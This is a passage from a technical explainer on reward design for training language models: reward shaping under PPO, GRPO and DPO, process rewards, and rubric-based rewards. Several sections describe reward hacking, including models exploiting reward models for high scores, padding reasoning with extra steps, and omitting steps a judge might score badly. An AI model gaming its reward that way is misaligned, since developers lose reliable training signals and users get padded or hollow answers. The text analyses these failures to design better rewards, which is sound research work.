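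The curve keeps single responses to a prompt in the same order but can reverse the order of policies. Suppose one policy always leads the reference by 1 point, while another leads by 4 half the time and trails by 1 the other half. The uneven policy has the higher average before the curve is applied, 1.5 against 1. Afterwards the steady policy has the higher average, 0.73 against 0.63. Fu and colleagues intend this change, because they found that very high scores were more likely to come from exploiting the reward model than from better responses.

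When trained with PPO on the raw scores, Gemma2-2B, a small language model, won only 0.1% of comparisons with its starting version on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, after adjustment for length. With the sigmoid, it won 70.8%. A simpler method, which rescaled scores by their running minimum and maximum, reached 67.0%. This rescaling did not apply to the KL penalty, so if it shrank the scores, the penalty counted for more and held the model closer to its starting point.

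The sigmoid helped less under GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute much of its benefit under PPO to steadier training of the value network, which GRPO does not have.

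## What does the theorem imply for training a language model?

Each new token makes the text longer, so a language model never returns to an earlier state, and only one sequence of tokens leads from the prompt to any given partial response. A learner in the corridor, by contrast, can walk in circles or reach the same square by different routes.

In language-model training, the formula for potential-based shaping is easy to satisfy. Suppose a designer adds 2 points for the first token of a response, nothing for the second and 1 point for the third. If the potential of each partial response is the total bonus so far, the potentials are 0 before the first token, then 2, 2 and 3. Without discounting, each bonus is the difference between two neighbouring potentials. The same construction works for any bonus on any token, so the potential-based form alone doesn't guarantee that the objective stays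 the same. Whether it does depends on the potential of the finished response.

### Group-relative training cancels the shaping

Suppose there is no discounting and every finished response has a potential of zero. The shaping rewards along a response add up to

Φ(finished response) − Φ(prompt) = −Φ(prompt)

GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so shaping changes every score in a group by the same amount. If response i had the score rᵢ, it now has rᵢ − Φ(prompt). The group's average also falls by Φ(prompt), so the difference between them stays the same:

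[rᵢ − Φ(prompt)] − [mean − Φ(prompt)] = rᵢ − mean

The standard deviation measures only how far the scores spread, so it stays the same too. For example, if two of four responses are correct, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. With a potential of 0.4 for the prompt, the scores become 0.6, 0.6, −0.4 and −0.4, but the advantages do not change.

The 1999 theorem guarantees only that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Here, shaping also leaves every update unchanged, so it cannot speed up training, even on hard problems. When a group has no correct response, every score falls from 0 to −0.4 and every advantage remains zero, however well the potential measures progress.

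The cancellation requires the trainer to add up each response's rewards before comparing responses. Shao and colleagues also described a version of GRPO for process rewards that compares step rewards before adding them up. It subtracts the average of all step rewards in the group from each step's reward and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. It then credits each token with the sum of the normalized rewards from its own step onwards.

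In that version, even correct shaping can favour long responses. Suppose a prompt with potential 0.4 gets two wrong responses, one with two steps and one with six, and the only rewards are the shaping rewards. Each response's rewards total −0.4, so the average over all eight steps is −0.1. Subtracting this average adds 0.1 to each step's reward, which brings the short response's total to −0.2 and the long one's to +0.2. Training then makes the opening of the long wrong response more probable.

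### A potential on the finished response is a bonus

If finished responses have potentials of their own, the score of response i becomes

rᵢ + Φ(finished response i) − Φ(prompt)

Subtracting the group's average removes the prompt's potential but not the differences in potential between finished responses. These differences come from the final-state term that Grześ found in tasks that end. This term matters more for a language model than for a robot in a maze because the final state contains everything the model wrote, so that state's potential can be a score for length, tone or anything else about the response. A designer can call any such bonus potential-based shaping by setting the potential of every unfinished response to zero.

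A KL penalty makes it possible to calculate how much such a bonus changes the model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give this equation for the best policy π* under a penalty of strength β:

β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and V* is the best achievable value of a state once future penalties are included. Adding the equation up over all tokens of a response cancels the values in between. The value at the end is zero, which leaves

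β log [π*(response) / π_ref(response)] = r(response) − V*(prompt)

For two responses A and B to the same prompt, V*(prompt) is the same. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp[(r(A) − r(B)) / β]

Correct shaping subtracts Φ(prompt) from the rewards of both answers, A and B, so the odds between them stay the same. If a bonus gives A 0.1 points more than B and β is 0.1, it multiplies the odds by exp(1), about 2.7. Two equally correct answers that the reference model writes equally often would then split their combined probability about 73% to 27%. With β at 0.04, the coefficient in DeepSeekMath, the same bonus multiplies the odds by about 12, and the split becomes about 92% to 8%.

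These figures describe the optimum for rewards on a fixed scale. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which can make a tiny bonus count as much as a correct answer. If all four responses in a group are correct and two of them earn an extra 0.01, the scores are 1.01, 1.01, 1 and 1. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as when two of the four answers were wrong. An extra 0.1 would produce the same advantages, so shrinking the bonus doesn't reduce its effect in such a group.

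### Where shaping can still matter

Shaping can affect training if the trainer gives different credit to different tokens. Many methods credit each token with the rewards that follow it. If finished responses have a potential of zero, the shaping rewards from state s onwards add up to −Φ(s), so a token chosen in state s gets the final reward minus Φ(s).

Suppose Φ estimates the chance of a correct answer and is 0.8 once the model has found the key step of a proof. The next token then gets 0.2 if the proof succeeds and −0.8 if it fails, instead of 1 or 0. A success that was already likely therefore has little effect on the tokens after the key step.

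Such a subtraction is called a *baseline*. It leaves the average update unchanged because Φ(s) is the same whichever token the model picks next. Raising one token's probability means lowering others, so equal credit for every possible token cancels out on average. A good baseline reduces the random variation between updates, which lets the model learn from fewer responses. The group average in GRPO is also a baseline, but a cruder one because it stays the same throughout a response.

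Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, went a step further. Their method, which trainers commonly use with PPO, starts with a learned value estimate V and computes for each action

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the task reward plus shaping with V as the potential. The method then adds up the current and later values of δ, multiplying by γλ for each step of delay, where λ is a second number between 0 and 1:

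credit for an action = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

The values cancel when λ is 1, leaving only the baseline. If λ is below 1, the later terms shrink too fast to cancel the earlier ones, so the potential affects the credit directly.

Suppose a three-step solution ends in a wrong answer and rewards are not discounted. The value network estimates the chance of success at 0.5 before the first step, 0.9 after it and 0.3 after the second.

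| Step | Change in estimated success | Credit, λ = 0 | Credit, λ = 0.5 | Credit, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.025 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 to 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.75 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 to 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

With λ at 1, the good first step gets a penalty because the solution failed later, whereas with λ at 0 it gets credit for the improvement it made. This credit is useful if the network's estimates are right. But if the network overrates confident wording, the model gets immediate credit for sounding confident, and the later correction applies to other tokens.

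Schulman and colleagues warn that this kind of error is worse than random variation, because training may settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data. The policy invariance theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to the full return, and a λ below 1 replaces that return with an estimate.

The discount factor introduces a separate error. Schulman and colleagues wanted to maximise undiscounted reward and used γ only to reduce variance. By their analysis, setting γ below 1 largely removes effects that arrive more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps after an action. When γ is 0.99, that limit is about 100 tokens, a small part of a 23,000-token reasoning response.

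A designer might also add a separate potential Φ to a PPO trainer that already has a value network. If the network's current estimate is V, each δ becomes

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) = r + γ[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [V(s) + Φ(s)]

With shaping, the model gets exactly the credit it would get without shaping if the value network's estimates were V + Φ instead of V. Shaping so acts as a correction to the value estimates, much like the starting estimates in Wiewiora's result for Q-learning. Its benefit should fade as the network's own estimates improve.

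### Rewards that preferences cannot tell apart

Rafailov and colleagues applied the same cancellation to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred, without first training a reward model. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their total rewards.

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by potential-based shaping without discounting. If the potential is zero at the end, switching between the rewards shifts the totals of two responses to the same prompt by the same amount. The difference between the totals stays the same, so both rewards predict the same preferences. For example, a reward could give a correct proof its point at the last token or at the line that settles the argument. Comparisons between whole proofs,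 however many, could not show which of these rewards a judge had in mind.

Their main theorem states that every family of equivalent rewards contains one of the form

r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) − β log π_ref(a | s)

DPO receives one judgement per pair of responses, but the trained model implies a reward for every token. By the equation for the best policy given earlier, this reward is the original reward shaped with V* as the potential, so it equals the token's advantage under the best policy. How closely these token rewards match the advantages under the judges' true reward depends on the training data.

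The theorem also explains why an ambiguity in a language model's scores is harmless. The model computes a score for each possible next token, then converts the scores to probabilities. Adding the same number to every score in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged and changes the implied token rewards only by a difference in potential, so the new rewards belong to the same family.

Rafailov and colleagues looked for signs of token-level credit in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained to summarise Reddit posts. In one example, a user had asked whether to negotiate a $38,000 offer for an entry-level job. The researchers altered a correct summary of the post to mention $250,000 and a management position. The implied rewards changed mainly at the tokens containing the false details. The example is encouraging, though the researchers describe the evidence as qualitative.

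They also used the implied rewards for beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. GPT-4 judged the summaries better than the reference summaries 10–15% more often with five candidates than without search. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and won less often. Rafailov and colleagues see this as a sign of over-optimising the reward.

### Testing three claims of invariance

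Several papers from 2026 claim that their added rewards do not change a language model's optimal policy. A reader can check this claim by looking at the potential of the finished response.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a *thinking reward model* to judge the quality of reasoning separately from the correctness of the answer. Its training data consisted of 103,000 pairs of solutions with correct answers. Another language model had compared each pair for sound steps, clear organisation and lack of repetition. During GRPO training, the total reward was

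r = v × [1 − α + α × q]

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the thinking score on a scale from 0 to 1, and α is 0.2. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1.

Zhang, Li and colleagues state that this reward has the same set of optimal policies as v alone. Their derivation sets the potential of a partial response to its thinking score if the final answer turns out correct, and to zero otherwise. The differences in potential cancel along the response, and the prompt's score is zero, leaving only the score of the finished response, multiplied by γᵀ for a response of T tokens. They then apply the Bellman proof from 1999 without setting the final potential to zero. The potential also depends on whether the final answer will be correct, which a partial response does not yet determine.

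A simple case contradicts the claim. Suppose two policies always answer correctly, but the first has a thinking score of 0.9 and the second has 0.5. Both are optimal under the verifier's reward. Under the new reward they earn 0.98 and 0.90, so only the first can be optimal.

If policies can choose any response and there is no KL penalty, any optimal policy under the new reward is also optimal for the verifier. Any correct answer earns at least 0.8 and any wrong one earns nothing, so an optimal policy gives a correct answer whenever it can. Among policies that make mistakes, the new reward can still change the ranking, as the bonus for short programs did.

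Zhang, Li and colleagues explain that a verifier gives every correct solution the same score, while their reward creates useful differences between those solutions. These differences are why the bonus helps, and also why it fails the theorem's test. A bonus that satisfied the theorem would have created no differences for GRPO to use.

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes a similar mistake with a small network that scores a response based on the content of the prompt and the response. Chu constrains this score to be approximately a sum of differences in token potentials. In the proof sketch, Chu correctly notes that the sum depends only on the first and last states, but then wrongly concludes that it does not depend on the policy, even though the last state is the response the policy wrote.

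The network's training goal also conflicts with the conditions for invariance. Chu trains the network so that the combined reward separates preferred responses from rejected ones. A score that met the conditions would be the same for both responses, so it could not help separate them. Chu reports that adding the score to GRPO raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 44.5% to 53.4%. If that gain is real, the changed objective produced it. The result needs replication because it comes from a single-author preprint that tested one base model.

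*Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts, at each token, how much of a response is still to come. The prediction is a number between −1 and 0, where values near 0 mean the end is close. The paper distinguishes two ways to use this prediction in training. As a penalty on length, it changes the objective, which is appropriate if short responses are part of the goal. As a potential, the paper correctly states, it leaves the objective unchanged if three conditions hold: the shaping formula has the same discount factor as the task, the prediction model stays frozen during training, and the end of the response has a potential of zero.

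Zhang, Yang and colleagues did no reinforcement learning with the model, so we don't yet know whether such shaping helps. It cannot help ordinary GRPO because of the cancellation, but it could help a method that credits tokens separately, at least while that method's own value estimates are poor.

The theorem's condition on the discount factor is easy to break, because trainers usually add up a language model's rewards without discounting. If the shaping formula then uses a γ of 0.99, each intermediate state adds −0.01 × Φ(s) to the total. These potentials are negative, so the added amount is positive, and it is close to 0.01 for a state far from the end. A hundred extra tokens would add almost 1 point, about the typical reward for a correct answer. The model would therefore be rewarded for delaying the end, although the signal was meant to mark progress towards it. Setting γ to 1 in the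 shaping formula fixes this without changing the prediction model.

### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

Mathematical reasoning was the first major test of process rewards for language models. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers for school-level word problems. Both produced similar numbers of correct answers, but with feedback on steps, fewer of those answers came from faulty reasoning. A year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used human labels to train a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. It picked correct solutions out of many samples more reliably than a model trained on final answers.

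Using such scores to choose among finished solutions is relatively safe, because the model that wrote the solutions cannot adapt to the scores. In reinforcement learning the model can adapt, so the way the trainer combines the scores matters. If each step earns a score between 0 and 1 and the trainer adds them up, an extra step can never lower the total. A model can then raise its reward by splitting one step into three or repeating a safe remark.

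The table compares four rules on a made-up solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The padded version repeats the last step twice, with the same score each time. In the last row, the answer is correct and the estimated chance of success at the start is 0.5.

| Rule | Original | Padded |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Sum of the differences between scores | 0.9 | 0.9 |
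| Lowest score | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total change in the chance of success | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Subtracting the group's average from every step's score, as Shao and colleagues do, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the average is 0.7, an extra step that scores 0.8 still adds 0.1 before rescaling, while one that scores 0.6 now subtracts 0.1. The model still gains from padding its answer with steps that score above average.

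Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, proposed using differences between scores, a method they call Delta. Each step earns its own score minus the next step's score, multiplied by a weight α. The last step before the final one keeps its whole score, and the final step earns only the reward for a correct answer. Adding up the rewards from step k onwards cancels all the later scores:

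credit for step k = α × (score of step k) + reward for a correct answer

Later steps no longer add to this credit. The formula resembles potential-based shaping but does not preserve the objective, because the term left over is the score of the step itself. In potential-based shaping, that term is the potential of the state before the step, which the step cannot influence. Here, the matching deduction is applied to the previous step, before the model chooses this one.

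Training can therefore favour a high-scoring step over one that leads to a correct answer more often. Suppose α is 0.1. If one step scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer 70% of the time, its average credit is 0.79. Another step that scores 0.5 and leads to a correct answer 72% of the time gets only 0.77, so training favours the first.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Delta and a companion method, Clip, which caps each step's score at a threshold. With the cap alone, every extra step still earns a positive reward. If the designer also subtracts the threshold from every capped score, steps that reach the threshold earn zero and the rest lose points, so padding no longer raises the total reward. The survey also lists methods that correct step rewards with a local average or a learned penalty for length.

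Setlur and colleagues, in *Rewarding Progress*, suggested in 2024 that a step's reward should measure how much it changes the chance of success. A correct but useless remark changes nothing and earns nothing. They estimate the chance with a separate model, the *prover*, which tries to complete the solution from each point. Once a solution is finished, its chance of success is 1 or 0 whichever prover is used, so the total progress is

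reward for a correct answer − the prover's chance of success at the start

If this were added to the ordinary reward as a single score per response, it would only rescale the reward for correct answers, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the rescaling. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with its own progress in addition to the final result. A step that makes the problem easier for the prover then gets extra credit even if the model in training fails to finish the solution. This can speed up learning, but only with a prover whose progress is a useful guide for the model.

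*Stop Summation*, a 2025 paper, replaces the sum with the minimum. Each step gets the lowest score from that step onwards, so many good steps can't make up for a bad one. According to the paper, training on summed scores collapsed almost immediately, while training on the minimum did about as well as training with rewards from checked answers. But the minimum is also biased, because an extra step can lower it but never raise it. A model may therefore gain by leaving out a necessary step that the reward model might score badly.

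### Do process rewards improve reasoning?

When DeepSeek described the training of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons. First, general reasoning text has no clear division into steps. Second, it is difficult to decide whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels are expensive to produce in large numbers. Third, a learned reward model is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek still considered such models useful for ranking finished responses.

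*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports similar difficulties in linear algebra and logical inference. The researchers divided the reasoning into steps at sentence ends, line breaks or special tags. They tried rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately and in weighted combinations. They scored the steps with a language model judge, rules that checked intermediate values, or measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these designs gave a useful learning signal with any of three model sizes on either dataset. Where a plausible signal existed, it suited only one kind of problem.

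Zhang, Li and colleagues report more favourable results. They trained three models with GRPO, using the verifier alone, the verifier with an existing process reward model, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, or the verifier with their thinking reward model. They added either reward model's score through the same formula, with α set to 0.2. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks of general and scientific reasoning and five of mathematics.

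| Model and benchmarks | Verifier only | With process reward model | With thinking reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, general | 17.3% | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 32.5% | 33.3% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, general | 27.9% | 30.1% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 44.0% | 44.5% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general | 27.9% | 29.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 20.4% | 23.2% | 24.2% |

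The process reward model raised the verifier's result by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points, and the thinking reward model raised it by 2.0 to 3.9. Both required moderately more compute. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model took 176 GPU hours with the verifier alone, 196 with the thinking reward model and 208 with the process reward model.

These gains do not resolve DeepSeek's objections to rewarding individual steps. The formula combines a score for the reasoning with the verifier's result into one reward for the whole response, and GRPO gives every token in that response the same advantage. The model earns nothing for a high-scoring step in a wrong solution, which blocks the simplest form of reward hacking. On the hardest problems, where no response in a group is correct, the reasoning score has no effect.

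Chu reports that simply adding up step scores under GRPO gave a larger gain, raising the MATH score from 44.5% to 50.2%. This is hard to reconcile with the collapse described in *Stop Summation*. Chu does not report how long the responses became, so we can't tell whether the model avoided padding or padded its responses without lowering its score.

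## How are written criteria used to train instruction following?

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but most requests to a language model have no single correct answer. Someone who asks for a list of hiking trails may want the list to have a certain length, order and layout, and a response can get some of these right and others wrong. Developers can write these requirements as a rubric, use a verifier to decide which criteria a response meets, and train the model on the resulting score.

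### From shared principles to a rubric for each prompt

Early methods of this kind applied the same written principles to every prompt. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be less harmful without human labels for harmful responses. People wrote a short list of principles, and a language model used them to give feedback. One aim was to be able to change the training objective without collecting new labels each time.

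Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used a collection of narrower rules at OpenAI, such as that refusals should not be judgmental. A language model graded responses against the rules. The trained model reached an F1 score of 97.1 for safety behaviour, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. (F1 combines two success rates into one figure, which is low if either rate is low.)

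Later methods use a separate rubric for each prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat this and the earlier approach as the same idea at different levels of detail. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, found that a fixed set of generic criteria, such as whether a response is concise, worked less well than criteria written for each prompt.

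### Who writes the criteria?

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, give an example of a rubric written by an expert. A user wants a revised list of hikes in the Ozarks, and the expert has split the request into seven yes-or-no questions. They ask whether the response:

- recommends 5 to 8 hikes in the Ozarks
- gives each hike a heading in bold, italics and underlining
- follows each heading with one to three short paragraphs
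- orders the hikes from shortest to longest by average time
- states the time at the end of each section
- writes the time in the requested format
- replaces two trails from the previous draft with others

He et al., who worked mainly at Meta, built a benchmark of 1,645 conversations with rubrics of this kind. Whoever wrote a prompt also wrote its rubric, and other people then reviewed the rubric. To keep the benchmark difficult, the researchers included only prompts on which a language model had failed.

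HealthBench, a medical benchmark that Arora and colleagues published in 2025, applies the method to questions where content matters more than layout. According to Gunjal and colleagues, it has 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, or roughly ten per conversation. The criteria cover several aspects of quality, so a model receives a score for each aspect as well as an overall score.

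Experts cannot write rubrics for every training prompt, so researchers often have language models write them. Gunjal and colleagues gave questions and reference answers to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini and asked for criteria labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a fault to avoid). One question was how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The essential criteria are using the correct formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. Explaining why doctors give only part of the calculated dose at first is labelled important.

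Whether rubrics were written from reference answers made more difference than whether a human or a model wrote them. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. It scored 34.8% after training with human-written rubrics and 35.9% with rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers. When o3-mini wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the score was 32.0%.

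In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) worked without reference answers. They collected responses of varying quality from four small models, then asked a larger model to list all the ways those responses could fail. Training on these checklists gave better results than training on checklists extracted from the instruction alone. On FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, the model met every constraint 75.3% of the time with the response-based checklists and 72.8% with the instruction-only ones. The researchers suggest that a checklist taken directly from the instruction gives an already trained model little new information.

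He and colleagues trained a model on thousands of expert rubrics to write new ones. Its criteria matched the experts' with an F1 of 0.79, up from 0.64 before training, so the generated rubrics still omitted some of the experts' criteria or added others.

### How does a verifier judge each criterion?

The verifier receives the conversation, the response and the rubric, and returns a verdict on each criterion. In the hiking example, the response met six of the seven criteria and failed the other because its headings were bold but had no italics or underlining.

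Language models make many mistakes at this task. He and colleagues compared verdicts from Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's models, with those of human experts and found an F1 of only 0.515. They first trained the model to imitate expert evaluations, which raised F1 to 0.656. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the share of verdicts that matched the expert's, which raised F1 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723.

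A rubric can make a weaker judge more useful. Gunjal and colleagues deliberately made one answer worse in each of a set of pairs of medical answers, then tested judges of several sizes on the pairs. Every judge picked the better answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most.

Some criteria are easier for a program to check than for a language model. For example, language models are poor at counting letters, but a few lines of code can do it exactly. Viswanathan and colleagues had a model write a checking program whenever it was highly confident that code could determine whether a response met the criterion. They averaged the program's result, 0 or 100, with the score from a language model judge.

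The two kinds of check can correct each other. When a prompt asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, one response was correct and another mixed a few Spanish words with fragments of other languages. The program gave both responses 100 points, but the judge, using the checklist, gave the correct one 95.2 and the other 0. The score on FollowBench was 73.6% after training with programs alone, 73.8% with the judge alone, and 75.3% with both. But when Viswanathan and colleagues started from a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, leaving out the programs raised its score from 51.7% to 55.3%.

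Careful judging takes a lot of computing time. In this study, the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored every criterion 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. Grading the data took 92 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, while training took about three hours. Using five scores per criterion cut grading to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit, but the gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

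### How do the verdicts become one number?

Gunjal and colleagues give each criterion a weight, w, and set its verdict, c, to 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Suppose a rubric for the bicarbonate question gives 5 points for the right dose, 3 for showing the calculation and 2 for explaining the caution, and deducts 4 for misstating the patient's data. To use the formula, the designer replaces the deduction with 4 points for not misstating the data, so the maximum is 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 14.

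A response scores (5 + 2 + 4)/14 = 11/14, or about 0.79, if it gives the right dose and the explanation and gets the data right but omits the calculation. A response that meets all three positive criteria but misstates the data scores 10/14, or about 0.71. The second response scores lower, although it meets more of the positive criteria, because misstating the data loses 4 points and omitting the calculation loses 3.

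The wording of a fault has to match the sign of its weight. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, for example as avoiding misinformation, and give them a weight of +0.9 in training. One pitfall in their medical dataset instead describes the fault itself, a failure to mention the risks of overcorrection. If that pitfall had a positive weight, a judge that took the wording literally would reward the omission. In one of their tests, removing all pitfalls left the result unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that it is hard for language models to predict which faults will matter.

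*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different formula, which subtracts points for faults and divides by the positive points only. The two responses above would then score 7/10 and (10 − 4)/10 = 6/10. The choice of formula makes no difference under standard GRPO, because for a given prompt the two formulas differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant, and the comparison within the group removes both.

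The relative weights do matter, and a weighted sum also loses information. In the bicarbonate example, a response that gets only the dose wrong scores 9/14, as does one that gets the dose right but omits both the calculation and the explanation. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, address this problem with a model from educational testing. They estimate how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from bad ones, then infer a response's quality from its pattern of verdicts. The method assumes that better responses are more likely to meet each criterion. That may not hold for a rubric that rewards both brevity and detail, because improving one often worsens the other.

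A designer can also let the judge weigh the criteria. In the version of *Rubrics as Rewards* that did best overall, the judge received all the criteria with their importance labels and gave the response a single rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle and hard to tune, but a single rating doesn't show which criteria produced it, as a weighted sum does. In a separate test, removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so it is not clear that the weights helped.

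The strictest rule gives a reward of 1 if the response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. He et al. used it for their main results. Under this rule, the list of hikes with the wrong headings scores 0.

### How does the number change the model?

Most of these methods use GRPO. Suppose the model writes four responses to the bicarbonate question, and they score 14, 11, 10 and 5 points out of 14. GRPO subtracts the average score, 10, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of about +1.23, +0.31, 0 and −1.54. Training makes the first two responses more probable and the last one less probable. It neither encourages nor discourages the third, which misstated the patient's data, because its advantage is 0.

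Even if the verifier finds that only one number is wrong, the update treats that number and the correct dose alike. A criterion that all four responses meet adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect their order. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that uses more of this information. The method groups criteria by the capability they test, gives extra help to weak capabilities and is designed to preserve gains in each one during training. The paper reports an improvement of up to 7.43 points over the starting model on scientific questions.

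Viswanathan and colleagues used DPO instead. They sampled two responses to each prompt, calculated a weighted average for each, and marked the one with the higher average as preferred. They kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion. Since DPO uses only the order within each pair, a change in the weights matters only if it changes which response is preferred or which pairs the researchers keep.

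### Why these criteria usually define the objective

The criteria in these rubrics describe parts of a finished answer. Correct headings are part of what the hiker asked for, and a response that has them keeps the points, whereas potential-based shaping would subtract at the end whatever it had added along the way. A rubric score is therefore part of the objective, by the test of adding up the rewards over a whole attempt. If there is no other measure of success, the score is the whole objective, and changing a criterion changes what the model learns to do.

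*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics for a model's final response from rubrics for its intermediate steps. The methods described so far use the first kind. Their rewards reflect more levels of quality than pass or fail, but the model still receives them only after it has finished writing.

Ranasinghe, Pakin and O'Malley, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, call such a score a "partial-credit optimization signal". If no response in a group meets every criterion, an all-or-nothing reward gives them all zero and provides no training signal for GRPO, but a fractional score can still distinguish better responses from worse ones.

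Partial credit can also favour the reliable failure described earlier, in this case a policy that always meets nine of the ten criteria but never all ten. If the user needs all ten, the fractional score is only a proxy for meeting that need.

He and colleagues tested this choice with Llama 4 Maverick. The table gives the percentage of responses that met every criterion in three kinds of conversation.

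| Reward in training | Single-turn | Multi-turn | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

He and colleagues report an average of 55.7 for the mixed reward, but their three figures for it average 52.8, which would put it last of the three rewards instead of second. The all-or-nothing reward had the best average, which fits the argument above because that reward matches how the benchmark scores responses. He and colleagues also suggest that fractional scores may be noisier because the verifier makes mistakes on individual criteria. But the fractional reward did best on multi-turn conversations and worse than no training on single-turn ones. Neither explanation accounts for that pattern,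 and He and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

Fractional rewards can still increase complete success. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment that used the 402 single-turn prompts from the same benchmark and rewarded Qwen3-4B-Instruct for the share of criteria it met. On 81 prompts held back from training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 and the number of perfect responses from 21 to 30. Responses also became a third shorter, so the model did not gain by writing more. The true gain may be smaller, because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

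### Do rubrics train better models than other rewards?

A fair test changes only the reward. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used GPT-4o mini as the judge. In the simplest baseline, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In a stronger one, it also saw a reference answer. In their smaller HealthBench study, the model scored 23.9% with the simple rating, 31.7% with the reference answer, and 35.9% with rubrics that a language model had written from reference answers.

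Training with rubrics written without reference answers gave a score of 32.0%. This was only 0.3 points above the baseline that used the reference answer, though Gunjal and colleagues describe the improvement as significant. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the expert information in the reference answer.

In their main experiments, the best rubric method achieved a relative improvement of up to 31% over the simple rating on HealthBench. GPT-4o mini judged the responses in both training and evaluation, which could favour models that had learned its preferences. The relative improvement was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that is less open to this problem because it has fixed answers.

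Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists with ordinary reward models. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used the same prompts and DPO procedure, and changed only the method for choosing the better response in each pair.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork reward model | ArmoRM reward model | Judge without checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
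| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
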